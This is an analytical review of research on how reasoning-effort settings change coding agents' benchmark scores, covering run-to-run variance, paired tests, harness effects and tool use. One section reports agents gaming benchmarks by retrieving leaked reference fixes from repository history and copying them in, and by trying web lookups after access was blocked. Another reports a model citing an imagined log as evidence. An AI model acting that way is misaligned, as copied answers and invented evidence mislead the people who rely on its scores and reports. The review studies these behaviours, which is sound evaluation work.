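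*How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* tested Kimi K3 on the same tasks at four reasoning settings, and the model's success rate rose from 69.7 percent at low to 78.4 percent at high. These figures appear to pool four benchmarks, of which only SWE-bench Verified consists of coding tasks. The others involve customer service and general tool use, so the result supports a benefit for agents in general more than for coding agents.

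An effort sweep is informative only if the setting changes how much the model reasons, which it doesn't always do. When Weinberger and Hozez tested the effort control on seven open-weight models served by Together AI, the amount of computation stayed flat or moved in the wrong direction, so they left these models out of their effort experiments. Sun and colleagues, several of whom work at Together AI, used the same service for most of their runs with Inkling, Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, but the setting evidently had an effect in their experiment. Inkling's score on the mathematics competition AIME rose from 77.7 percent at low effort to 94.3 percent at max. For each of the eight models, the coding tasks it solved at every level cost more at the top setting than at the lowest reasoning setting.

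### Above high effort

Going from high to the top setting improves success much less reliably. On Terminal-Bench, it helped four models, left two unchanged and hurt two, for an average gain of 1.0 percentage point. GPT-5.6-sol fell from 76 to 73 tasks solved, and Kimi K3 fell from 72 to 65. Most models therefore got most of the benefit on this benchmark by the high setting.

On the corrected SWE-Bench Pro, raising the reasoning setting from high to the top level improved six models' scores and lowered two. The average gain was 5.4 points, compared with 3.2 points from low to high. Kimi K3 solved eight more tasks at max than at high, even though its Terminal-Bench results alone were a reason to avoid max. DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.6-terra each solved five more tasks at their top settings.

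Four of the eight models gained or stayed level at this step on both benchmarks, so the next table omits them. It shows the other evidence of losses, from four models that solved fewer tasks at the top setting than at high on at least one coding benchmark. The numbers are changes in tasks solved from high to extra high for the first two models, and from high to max for the other two. For DeepSWE, a task counts as solved if any of the four attempts passed.

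| Model | Terminal-Bench (89 tasks) | SWE-Bench Pro, corrected (44) | DeepSWE (113) | Hard SWE-bench tasks (25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | −3 | −1 | −1 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +4 | +1 | −5 | −2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0 | −5 | +10 | – |
| Kimi K3 | −7 | +8 | – | – |

Of the four models, only GPT-5.6-sol did worse every time, and all three losses were small. The other three did better on some benchmarks and worse on others. In the pooled results of *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, Kimi K3 showed no measurable gain between the high and max settings, so the same step on the same model has produced a loss, a gain and no change. Testing a model's settings on one benchmark therefore does not show which setting is best in general.

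The harness may explain part of this disagreement. The same researchers ran Kimi K3 in several harnesses on identical tasks at the same effort level, and it produced more than four times as much reasoning in one as in another. An agent at high effort in a harness that prompts a lot of reasoning could therefore reason more than an agent at max effort in a different harness. If reasoning stops helping beyond some point, agents in different harnesses will reach that point at different effort settings.

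Time and cost limits can also lower the success rate at the highest effort setting. On Terminal-Bench, each task has a time limit. On SWE-Bench Pro, Sun and colleagues followed the benchmark's rule that a run costing more than $5 counts as a failure even if its fix passes the tests. In Weinberger and Hozez's experiment, all six timeouts and all four empty submissions occurred at high or extra high effort. A lower success rate at the highest setting can therefore mean that the agent reached a time or cost limit rather than that it produced a worse fix.

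### Tasks that higher effort loses

The change in a model's total doesn't show how many tasks it gained and lost. At extra high reasoning, GPT-5.6-sol solved five Terminal-Bench tasks that it had failed at high, but failed eight that it had solved, so the net loss of three came from 13 changed outcomes. Sun and colleagues compared each model's lowest and highest reasoning levels on Terminal-Bench and found that every model failed at least one task at the highest level that it had solved at the lowest, including models whose totals rose a lot.

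Each task ran only once per level, so chance could produce some of these reversals. DeepSWE uses a stricter count, in which a model loses a task only if it solved the task at least once at the lower level and failed all four attempts at the higher one. Every model still lost at least one task at each step between neighboring levels. Claude Sonnet 5 gained seven tasks and lost 12 between high and extra high, so the number it solved at least once fell from 90 to 85. GLM-5.2 gained 18 and lost eight from high to max. Between the lowest and highest levels, four of the five models lost between two and 11 tasks. GPT-5.6-luna lost none, but it had solved only five tasks at the lowest level.

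The total number of tasks solved matters more than which ones are gained or lost to someone who can run an agent only once, because nobody knows in advance which tasks the agent will stop solving. The losses also matter to a developer whose agent already handles a fixed set of jobs at low effort, because a higher setting may solve more jobs overall but fail at a few that used to work.

Weinberger and Hozez describe two tasks in the SWE-bench experiment that Claude Opus 5 solved at low effort but failed at extra high effort. On one, it widened the scope of its edit and broke tests that had passed before. On the other, it ran out of time and submitted no change. At extra high effort it also solved one task that it had failed at low effort, so the number of solved tasks fell from 17 to 16. Neither failure recurred when the researchers reran the tasks, so the two cases show how a run can fail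 but don't establish that extra high effort makes such failures likely.

### Turning thinking off altogether

Results with thinking switched off are the hardest to interpret, although they should be the most direct test of whether reasoning helps. On Terminal-Bench, the three GPT-5.6 models each solved four to nine more tasks at low effort than with thinking off. Three other models solved fewer tasks at low effort: Claude Sonnet 5 dropped from 67 to 51, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved eight fewer, and Inkling solved ten fewer. Inkling solved more tasks with thinking off than at any of its four reasoning levels.

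The result for Claude Sonnet 5 is not strong evidence against reasoning, because Sun and colleagues apparently changed two settings at once. With thinking off, they apparently left the separate effort setting at its default. In the low-effort runs, they turned thinking on and set effort to low. Anthropic's effort setting also governs tool calls, so the low-effort agent could think but was also instructed to do less. That instruction may explain the 16 lost tasks better than the thinking does. Sonnet 5 also did worse at low effort than with thinking off on AIME, scoring 72.3 against 79.7 percent, even though that test involves no tools or repository.

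Low effort is also an odd stand-in for reasoning in general. Comparing thinking off with the top setting favors reasoning more clearly. Of the seven models that allow this comparison, five solved more Terminal-Bench tasks at the top setting, Claude Sonnet 5 solved the same number, and Inkling solved fewer. On the corrected SWE-Bench Pro, five models also solved more tasks at the top setting, one solved the same number, and GLM-5.2 solved fewer.

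In two results from Kapoor and colleagues, the effect of turning thinking on differed with the harness, the software around the model. CORE-Bench Hard asks agents to reproduce the results of published papers by installing the necessary software, running the code and reading the output. In the harness built for that benchmark, turning thinking on lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate from 35.6 to 24.4 percent, or from 16 to 11 of the 45 papers. In a general-purpose harness, it raised the rate from 31.1 to 37.8 percent, or from 14 to 17 papers. On SWE-bench Verified Mini the pattern reversed, and the same model gained two tasks in the specialized harness and lost one in the general one. These are single runs on small sets of tasks, so the pattern may not be stable, but they don't support the idea that thinking has the same effect on a model in every harness.

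An agent with thinking off may also compensate. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* reports that on SWE-bench Verified, Kimi K3 wrote about 12 times as many tokens in its visible replies and tool calls with thinking off as it did at low effort. Some of the work normally done in the reasoning had probably moved into the visible text and extra actions. The success rate across the four benchmarks was only slightly higher at low effort than with thinking off, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the reasoning contributed little.

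In another test, the same researchers let Kimi K3 reason as usual but deleted its reasoning at every step before it wrote its reply and tool call. The success rate fell from 89.0 to 73.0 percent on SWE-bench Verified and from 65.0 to 56.0 percent on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of general tool use.

This is the most direct evidence here that a coding agent's actions depend on the reasoning just before them, since the model, tasks and effort setting stayed the same. It may overstate the benefit, because the model wasn't trained to work without its own reasoning in the prompt, whereas thinking-off mode lets it work things out in its visible reply. Still, a 16-point drop is hard to reconcile with the view that reasoning generally hinders coding agents. Because the experiment removed all of the reasoning at once, it doesn't show whether the last few thousand tokens at maximum effort help.

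## How much of the measured loss is chance, task difficulty or leaked answers?

Most of the measured losses at the highest effort settings are no bigger than the differences between two runs with the same settings. Much of the link between long trajectories and failure comes from task difficulty, but that can't explain why a model scores lower at a higher effort setting on the same tasks. Agents also look up leaked answers more often at high effort, which raises their scores there and can hide a real loss.

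### Identical runs get different scores

A coding agent's score can change between runs even when the model, harness, settings and tasks stay the same. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three models in two harnesses, with two temperature settings for each combination. They ran each of these 12 setups ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of the ten runs were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart, depending on the setup. Qwen3-32B in one harness, for instance, solved between 21.4 and 26.4 percent of the tasks.

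Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At zero, it should always pick the most probable token and repeat itself exactly, but the scores still varied about as much. Servers process many requests in parallel, and tiny rounding differences can change which token ranks as most probable. That change then affects every later token.

Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero that began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning about an issue in Django, a Python web framework. The run that continued with "Let me search" searched a single file, inserted new code in the wrong place and failed. The run that continued with "Let me check" searched the whole directory and solved the task. If the two runs had used different effort settings, the setting would have looked like the cause of the different outcomes.

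The median standard deviation across the 12 setups was 1.5 points. With that much variation, a researcher needs about nine full runs per setting to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points. Scores vary more on smaller benchmarks. The standard deviation usually scales with the inverse square root of the number of tasks, so 1.5 points on 500 tasks corresponds to about 3.6 points on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench. The difference between two single runs there would have a standard deviation of about 5 points, which is larger than the 3.4-point fall in GPT-5.6-sol's score from high to extra high effort.

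Scores also understate how many task outcomes change between runs, because gains and losses mostly cancel out. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) counts the tasks that passed in one run and failed in the other. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a rerun changed a median of 13 percent of outcomes, or about six tasks. On an easier set of 445 tasks, reruns of one model changed 6 to 8 percent. Raising GPT-5.6-sol's effort setting from high to extra high changed 13 of 89 outcomes, or 15 percent. The benchmarks differ, so the comparison is rough, but raising the effort setting changed about the same share of outcomes as rerunning the hard tasks.

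A statistically significant result from one run can lose its significance when runs are combined. Liu and Han first ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in three harnesses on the larger set and got success rates within 0.2 points of one another. In the second run, one harness scored 3.4 points below another (corrected p = 0.024). Over both runs together, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

### A paired test for two effort settings

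When a model attempts the same tasks at two settings, the tasks with the same outcome at both settings don't help to show which is better. McNemar's exact test uses only the tasks whose outcome changed. If the two settings are equally good, each changed task is as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a fair coin. Let n be the number of changed tasks and k the smaller of the two counts, gains or losses. The two-sided p-value is then

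p = 2 × [C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,k)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i tasks out of n. This is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one, in either direction, when the setting makes no difference.

GPT-5.6-sol lost eight Terminal-Bench tasks and gained five. If the two settings were equally good, each of these 13 changes would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. Thirteen tosses can fall in 8,192 ways, and 2,380 of these (29 percent) have five heads or fewer. Doubling that to include equally uneven splits in the other direction gives a p-value of 0.58, so two equally good settings would produce a split at least this uneven more often than not. Claude Sonnet 5 lost 12 DeepSWE tasks and gained seven between high and extra high effort, which gives a p-value of 0.36.

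By the same formula, losing five tasks and gaining none gives a p-value of 2/32, or 0.0625. With one outcome per task at each setting, a net loss of five tasks or fewer therefore never reaches the customary threshold of 0.05, however many tasks the benchmark has. Of the seven losses above high effort in the previous section's table, only Kimi K3's drop from 72 to 65 on Terminal-Bench is larger than five tasks. It would pass the threshold only if the model lost seven tasks and gained none, or lost eight and gained one. Even then, it is the largest loss among 16 comparisons (eight models on two benchmarks), and one result near 0.05 among that many is not surprising.

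The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* results don't show a general loss either. Accuracy fell in 17 pairs and rose in 15 (p = 0.86). Among the Claude models alone, it fell in 13 and rose in nine (p = 0.52). Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 16 reproduced papers to 11 on CORE-Bench Hard, but a net loss of five is too small to pass the test.

The gains from low to high effort are much less likely to be due to chance. All seven models tested at both settings scored higher at high effort on Terminal-Bench, which gives a p-value of 0.016 under the assumption that effort makes no difference. On 25 hard bug fixes, Claude Sonnet 5 gained seven and lost none, which gives the same p-value. At high effort, o4-mini solved 83 more programming problems, far more than a rerun alone would add. Gains above high effort are less certain. Between high and max, GLM-5.2 gained 18 DeepSWE tasks and lost eight, for a p-value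 of 0.08.

A test may find no significant loss even if extra reasoning lowers the success rate. Liu and Han calculated that, with 45 tasks, researchers would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. With 445 tasks, they would detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five. Sun and colleagues used 44 tasks for SWE-Bench Pro, so they could easily have missed a real loss of several points.

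The same limit applies to Liu and Han's check of thinking mode, in which they turned thinking off for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the 45 hard tasks. The model's success rate fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose by 2.2 points in Claude Code and 3.4 points in OpenCode, another open-source harness. They infer that the effect depends on the pairing of model and harness. But 11 points is about five tasks, so chance is an equally good explanation.

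### Four attempts at every task

The DeepSWE data are better for measuring reversals because they include four attempts at every task. Every model still lost some tasks, even though a task counted as lost only if the model solved it at least once at the lower reasoning level and failed all four attempts at the higher one.

A difficult task can count as lost by chance. Suppose an agent has a 20 percent chance of solving a task on each attempt, at both effort levels. It has a 59 percent chance (1 − 0.8⁴) of succeeding at least once in four attempts at one level, and a 41 percent chance of failing all four at the other. The task therefore has a 24 percent chance (0.59 × 0.41) of counting as lost even though effort had no effect on it. For a task that the agent solves half the time, the chance is 6 percent.

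Claude Sonnet 5 evidently solved many tasks only some of the time. At extra high effort, two attempts solved 64.2 percent of the DeepSWE tasks on average, while four attempts solved 75.2 percent. The tasks it solves will therefore differ between any two sets of four attempts.

In a footnote, Sun and colleagues write that reversals in the repeated runs occur "at rates comparable to chance", and they decline to call them systematic decreases. The abstract omits this qualification and says that higher effort "frequently fails on tasks that lower effort solved". The paper doesn't show how they calculated the chance rate. One way would be to split the four attempts at a single effort level into two pairs and count the tasks that a model solves in one pair and fails in the other. If pairs from two different levels produced clearly more losses than pairs from the same level, higher effort would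 be making some tasks harder.

Another check is to rerun the tasks and see whether the same ones are lost. Liu and Han did this for two harnesses, and on 12 tasks exactly one harness succeeded in each of two runs. The same harness succeeded both times on five of these tasks and the successful harness switched on seven, so the first run did not predict the second. When they compared two models in the same harness, the same model succeeded both times on 10 of 15 such tasks. For reasoning effort, researchers have rerun only two reversals this way, both failures by Claude Opus 5 at extra high effort, and neither recurred.

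An agent may fail a task it solved before the user raised the effort setting, but this can also happen when the user reruns the agent without changing anything.

### Why failed trajectories are longer

Several studies have found that failed attempts are longer than successful ones, though length may not be the cause of failure. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) compared three agents on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench. Failures took about 20 more steps than successes in OpenHands and SWE-agent, and 49 more in Prometheus. Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026) found in *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* that DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5-nano used more tokens on the issues they failed to fix. They could not tell whether longer contexts confused the models or harder issues led to both more tokens and more failures.

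Failure can also make a run longer. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) examined 120 trajectories from three agents. RepairAgent took 40 steps on average when it failed and 22 when it succeeded. It keeps trying until it finds a fix or reaches its 40-step limit, so a failed attempt runs to the limit. AutoCodeRover stops after applying a patch, without testing it, and its failures were about as long as its successes. The sample contains only about ten successes per agent, and Bouzenia and Pradel say that their correlations do not establish causes. Still, one would expect this contrast if the agents' stopping rules produced the difference.

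Task difficulty also matters, because all 19 agents in Mehtiyev and Assunção's data took more steps on tasks that fewer agents could solve. When they compared different agents on the same task, the successful ones took more steps. That comparison controls for difficulty but not for how strong each agent is. Comparing one agent's successes with its failures keeps the agent the same, but the tasks then differ.

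In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each SWE-bench Verified task. They ranked each model's four runs on a task by token cost, which held the model and the task constant. (The similarly titled paper on Kimi K3 is a different study.) Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next and then leveled off. The introduction says that accuracy "degrades at the highest cost levels", but the results section describes only the leveling off. In the more expensive runs, agents viewed and edited the same files more often.

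This is the best observational evidence, and it shows no clear penalty for long trajectories. It can't settle the question, because the cost of a run depends partly on how the run goes. An agent that takes a wrong turn early may need many extra steps to recover, and those steps may help even if such runs still succeed less often than smooth ones. A costly run also need not contain much reasoning, because most of the tokens are input that the model rereads at each step.

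Adjusting statistically for difficulty would not solve the problem, because the available measures of difficulty are poor. SWE-bench Verified has human estimates of how long each fix would take, but Bai and colleagues found only a modest correlation between these estimates and token use (Kendall's tau of 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7 percent used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. The size of the fix is no better as a measure of difficulty. Mehtiyev and Assunção found 12 tasks that none of the 19 agents solved, although each fix changes at most ten lines in one file. The best agent found the right file every time, but in ten cases it misjudged where in the program's structure the fix belonged or how broad it should be.

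Researchers can separate the effect of reasoning length from that of task difficulty only by setting the amount of reasoning themselves. They would give the same model the same tasks at randomly assigned settings, run each setting several times, and count every attempt, including those that stop early or run out of time. The effort comparisons in the previous section come close to this design, so task difficulty can't explain the losses they found. Neither the regressions in the 2025 overthinking study nor any comparison of long and short trajectories meets this standard.

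Effort settings change what an agent does as well as how much it reasons, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. To isolate it, researchers could stop a trajectory partway, copy the files and the conversation, and let the agent continue many times from that point with either short or long reasoning before its next action. The experiment that deleted Kimi K3's reasoning comes closest to this design.

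Raju and colleagues tried to test the effect of prompt length directly by putting all the files needed for a fix into a single prompt of 64,000 tokens and asking for a patch. GPT-5-nano solved none of 100 tasks this way, compared with 31 percent as an agent. But the single prompt also left the model without tools or a way to test its work, so the prompt's length may not have caused the failures.

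### Agents that look up the answer

SWE-bench and SWE-Bench Pro use issues that project maintainers have already fixed, so the answers exist in the projects' later history and on the web. According to *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the environments agents were given contained those later changes, first in SWE-bench and then in SWE-Bench Pro. An agent could find the reference fix with ordinary commands for browsing the repository's history.

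Agents read the reference fix much more often at high effort. GPT-5.6-sol read it on 15.9 percent of Sun and colleagues' 44 SWE-Bench Pro tasks at low effort and on 75.0 percent at extra high. In one example, the model with thinking off fixed a validator using the issue text and the code, in 15 calls and for $0.19. At extra high effort it did the same work, then found the official fix in the repository history, copied the file over its own and checked that the two matched exactly. Both attempts passed, but the second took 27 calls and cost $1.00.

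Sun and colleagues then removed the old history and blocked network access except to approved package registries. GPT-5.6-sol's success rate at extra high effort fell from 77.3 to 59.1 percent. It failed eight tasks it had solved before and solved no new ones (p = 0.008). Its success rate at low effort in the corrected environment was also 59.1 percent, so extra high effort no longer improved its results.

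The next table shows how the leak affected all eight models. It gives tasks solved out of 44 at each model's lowest and highest reasoning settings:

| Model | Original environment | Corrected environment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 17 → 37 (+20) | 21 → 25 (+4) |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 25 → 32 (+7) | 22 → 27 (+5) |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 27 → 34 (+7) | 26 → 26 (0) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24 → 35 (+11) | 25 → 22 (−3) |
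| GLM-5.2 | 29 → 31 (+2) | 24 → 19 (−5) |
| Inkling | 8 → 29 (+21) | 11 → 24 (+13) |
| Kimi K3 | 29 → 41 (+12) | 24 → 31 (+7) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 26 → 37 (+11) | 24 → 32 (+8) |

The average gain from higher effort shrinks from 11.4 tasks to 3.6, so about two-thirds of the apparent gain came with access to the answers. For Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.2, the gain becomes a loss, though neither loss is statistically significant in the paired test.

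The correction may slightly understate what high effort can do, because a project's history and the web also have legitimate uses, such as finding out why someone wrote a piece of code. Even after Sun and colleagues had blocked access, GPT-5.6-sol tried to look up answers online on 68.2 percent of tasks at extra high effort and 9.1 percent at low effort. Those failed attempts used steps and money that the agent could have spent on the task.

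The same distortion appears on another benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, but some of the gain from higher effort remains without the leaked answers. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, June 2026), from the code-editor company Cursor, compares scores with and without access to the answers. With access, Claude Opus 4.8 gained 3.6 points from low to high effort and another 8.1 from high to max. Without access, it gained 4.9 points and then 2.8, and its score still rose at every level, from 74.4 percent at low to 82.0 percent at max. GPT-5.5 stayed between 74.2 and 74.7 percent from medium to extra high. Jain gives no error bars, so the smaller changes may be chance.

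Agents retrieve official fixes often enough to affect any result from these benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Pro, Jain found that Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63 percent of its successes at max effort. Liu and Han discarded their early runs on SWE-bench Verified because DeepSeek and Qwen models with web access had fetched the official fix in 71 percent of attempts. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes using a fresh repository history and blocking GitHub's domains to prevent retrieval, but warns that agents may still find the fix in other ways.

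Claude Sonnet 5's gain on the 25 hard bug fixes passes the paired test, but the tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, and if the agent could reach the public fixes, some of the gain may come from copying them. The gains on DeepSWE are more reliable because its developers wrote original tasks instead of reusing old issues. GPT-5.6-luna's steep rise there is too large to be chance and is unlikely to come from copied fixes.

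## How does long thinking change when an agent uses its tools?

A coding agent can learn what a file contains by opening it, or it can predict the contents from the file's name and its knowledge of similar projects. Longer reasoning gives it more opportunities to predict. Some reasoning models keep thinking when they could use a tool, but the clearest measurements of this come from mathematics problems and simulated office work. In software repositories, agents often make more tool calls at higher reasoning effort.

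### Reasoning from something the agent has not seen

Suppose the agent fixing the `parse_duration` bug starts reasoning before it opens the file. It reasons that the function probably matches the string against a pattern, that the pattern doesn't allow a space, and that an optional space would fix it. It then works out which existing tests the new pattern would pass and plans an extra test. When it opens the file, it finds that the function has no pattern and reads the string one character at a time, so all its reasoning after the first guess was about code that doesn't exist.

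In this case the agent loses only time and tokens, because it has to open the file to edit it. It may never check other guesses, for example that no other module relies on the function rejecting spaces. If that guess is wrong, the fix works for the reported string but breaks something else.

A model can start treating its guesses as facts because it reads its earlier reasoning in the same prompt as the tool results. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a study of models diagnosing faults in cloud systems, lists an extreme form of this as a failure type. The model writes that it cannot call its tools, assumes a log shows a refused connection, and then cites the imagined log as evidence in its final answer.

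A simple calculation shows how quickly unchecked guesses add up. Suppose a fix depends on six assumptions, each with a 90 percent chance of being right. If they are independent, the chance that all six hold is

0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

Now suppose the agent starts with a search that prints the function and every line that calls it. The output settles three of the six guesses, and the agent can correct any of those three that were wrong. The chance that the other three are all right is 0.9³, or about 0.73.

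The early search also saves tokens. Suppose the agent writes the same amount of reasoning after each assumption, and all of it depends on the assumptions made so far. On average, about 30 percent of the reasoning then depends on a false assumption. If the search settles three assumptions at the start, this share drops to about 9 percent. In either case, a test at the end could reveal an error, but it might not show which assumption was false.

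Independence is a strong condition here, because an agent that has misjudged a project's conventions is likely to be wrong about several things at once. The chance that all six assumptions hold would be 0.9 if they were always all right or all wrong together, and 0.4 if no two were ever wrong at the same time. Without independence, the figure of 0.53 holds only if 90 percent is the chance that each assumption is right given that all the earlier ones were.

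### Predicting what code will do

An agent can also go wrong when it has all the information. The result of a test follows from the code, so a model that has read the code could in principle work it out. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, measured how well models do this kind of exact step-by-step tracking, mainly on puzzles that require a correct sequence of operations. They assume that the error rate grows with the number of steps d:

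ε(d) = ε₀ + γd/L

Here ε₀ is the error rate at the start and γ/L is the increase per step. The chance of getting through m steps without an error is then at most

exp(−mε₀ − γm(m+1)/2L)

The constants used for GPT-4o give an error rate that starts at 2 percent and rises by 0.1 percentage points per step, so the chance of having made no error drops to one half after 22 steps. GPT-4o's measured accuracy was 78 percent on puzzles that need 10 operations and 34 percent on those that need 30. Twelve models solved 17 to 42 percent of the puzzles by reasoning alone, and 76 to 94 percent by reasoning with tools.

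In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) found the same contrast on a different artificial task, reconstructing a logical formula one term at a time. They gave the model all the correct earlier terms and asked only for the next one. Accuracy still collapsed as the formula grew, unless the model could write and run code.

Coding agents rarely have to trace 30 exact operations in their reasoning, so these numbers do not carry over to bug fixing. They suggest, however, that predicting a test's result becomes less reliable as the test involves more computation, whereas running the test takes one call regardless. This supports using tools, which an agent can do at any effort setting.

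### Reasoning models that leave a tool unused

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, gave three Qwen3 models a Python tool and problems from BeyondAIME, a hard mathematics benchmark. In 400 attempts with the tool available, the thinking models hardly ever called it:

| Model | Tool calls per attempt | Accuracy without the tool | Accuracy with the tool |
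|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.07 | 54.3% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 0.00 | 66.0% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 1.38 | 51.3% | 39.5% |

The thinking models evidently tended to reason rather than call the tool, but the table does not show that this lowered their accuracy. Mathematics problems contain all the information the model needs, and the larger thinking model solved two-thirds of them without any tool. Accuracy fell when the tool was available even though the model didn't use it, so the cause must be the changed prompt or setup. The instruction-tuned model, which did call the tool, lost the most accuracy, although Cheng and colleagues describe the drop as a weakness of thinking models in particular.

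In one of their examples, the larger thinking model had to count the distinct arrangements in a symmetry problem. It reasoned its way to 75.625, which can't be a count, and only then made a single call to Python. The call came too late to test the model's reasoning, because the model wrote its flawed assumptions into the program as fixed values. The program rounded the result down, which hid the contradiction, and the model answered 75 instead of the correct 88.

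Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, saw the same low tool use during training. They used reinforcement learning to train the 4B thinking model to solve problems with a code interpreter. The model rarely called the interpreter at first, and its calls fell to almost zero as training went on. The reward included a small bonus for each call, but a model that almost never calls a tool gets few chances to learn from it.

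Both teams got thinking models to use the tool by first fine-tuning them on examples of tool use, so the reluctance is not inherent in long reasoning. The reluctance also depends on the task. Yu and colleagues point out that similar models do use search engines to answer questions that need outside knowledge. Working in an unfamiliar repository is more like answering those questions than solving a mathematics problem.

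### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the unread email

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tests models in small simulated teams. In its "initiative" tasks, the model has its own job, and the shared workspace also contains a problem that no one is responsible for. To pass, the model has to notice that problem and act on it without being asked.

On 28 such tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro passed 52 percent of its runs at the default reasoning setting, the lightest available, and 27 percent at high effort. At high effort it generated 26 percent more tokens per run but made 54 tool calls instead of 89. It did not mention the unowned problem in any of its failed runs.

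In one task, the model plays a biologist who has to plan a laboratory run before a long weekend. The alarm on a freezer of irreplaceable samples still calls a manager who has left, and an unread email asks for a new contact by 16:00. At the default setting, Kimi K3.1 Pro found the email in its first round, sent its own details, and passed all three attempts. At high effort, it planned the laboratory run, answered every question from colleagues and opened other emails, but it never opened the one about the alarm and failed all three attempts.

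This fits the idea of thinking instead of acting better than the mathematics results do, because the model could not have discovered the email by reasoning about the laboratory run. Some of the initiative tasks involve software. In one, an engineer renames the measurements that a payment system records, but alarms that nobody maintains still use the old names. However, these tasks mostly test whether a model looks beyond its assignment, while SWE-bench tests whether an agent can fix a problem it is given.

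Kimi K3.1 Pro was also the exception. These are the pass rates on initiative tasks for all six models that Wu and colleagues ran at both settings:

| Model | Default | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 73% | 98% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 87% | 97% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 80% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 55% | 61% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 52% | 27% |

Based on the published error margins, a drop as large as Kimi's would occur by chance only about one time in a hundred. But it is the largest drop among 48 combinations of model and teamwork skill, so chance is a somewhat better explanation than that figure suggests. Kimi's score rose from 81 to 92 percent on another skill, repairing work that a weaker model had left in a bad state.

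Higher effort helped Gemini 4 Argon on one task and hurt it on another. In a task about a planned power cut, the model failed three times at the default setting, where it never opened the power company's email. At high effort it read the email and passed three times. In a negotiation over camping supplies, the model at the default setting asked what the other group needed and reached the best deal. At high effort it guessed those needs and proposed the same deal straight away. The guess was good, but when the other side refused, the model had nothing to support its proposal and gave in at once.

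### Longer thinking can lead to better calls

Fewer calls can also mean that an agent has chosen them well. In the training experiments by Yu and colleagues, some models thought briefly and called the code interpreter often, while others thought longer before each call and made fewer calls. The strongest models were consistently in the second group, and more than 70 percent of their calls succeeded. Calls by models in the first group succeeded much less often, because many were wrong or useless.

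These models differed in their starting points and training, so longer thinking may not be why the better ones made better tool calls. The tasks were also limited to mathematics, science questions and short programming problems. Even so, the result undermines any rule that treats few calls as a sign of overthinking.

*Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* similarly warns against judging models by how often they use a tool. Two strong models, GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.7, both scored 99.2 percent on the AIME 2025 competition problems with a tool available, but GPT-OSS-120B used it on 99.7 percent of problems and MiniMax-M2.7 on 66.4 percent.

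In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), which tests how agents search for the right tools, too little reasoning led to too many actions. Claude Sonnet 5 completed 12 of 20 episodes at low effort and all 20 at high effort in the benchmark's harder condition, a difference that chance would produce about three times in a thousand. All eight failures at low effort came from hitting the action limit. Low effort also used the most tokens per solved task of any setting, 13,274 compared with 11,652 at high effort.

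When an agent works in a repository, higher effort can increase the number of model calls it makes. Sun and colleagues found that on SWE-Bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6-sol solved at every effort level, it made 14.7 calls per task at low effort and 28.4 at extra high effort, though it used some of those calls to look up the leaked fix. An agent that replaced action with thought would make fewer calls at higher effort.

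Planning can also keep a weak agent working. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) tested three models with and without the planning part of a harness. Without planning, the median run of the smallest model, Nemotron-3 30B, shrank to five turns, and the share of its SWE-bench runs that ended without any edit rose from 27.8 to 68.6 percent. The two larger models took more turns without planning, with medians rising from 74 to 108 and from 53 to 68, and almost always made an edit. Planning is not the same as long reasoning, but the study compared the same models on the same tasks, and planning did not stop any of the three from acting.

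### What coding agents do before their first edit

The most direct test would be to run one coding agent at several effort levels and count the reasoning tokens before its first tool call and first edit, but none of the studies described here did this. Mehtiyev and Assunção came closest by recording the step at which each of their 19 agents first edited a file. Claude 3 Opus in SWE-agent edited immediately, while an agent with Claude Opus 4.5 made its first edit at step 9.4 on average. Agents that spent more of their first ten steps on edits tended to solve fewer tasks, with a correlation of −0.78.

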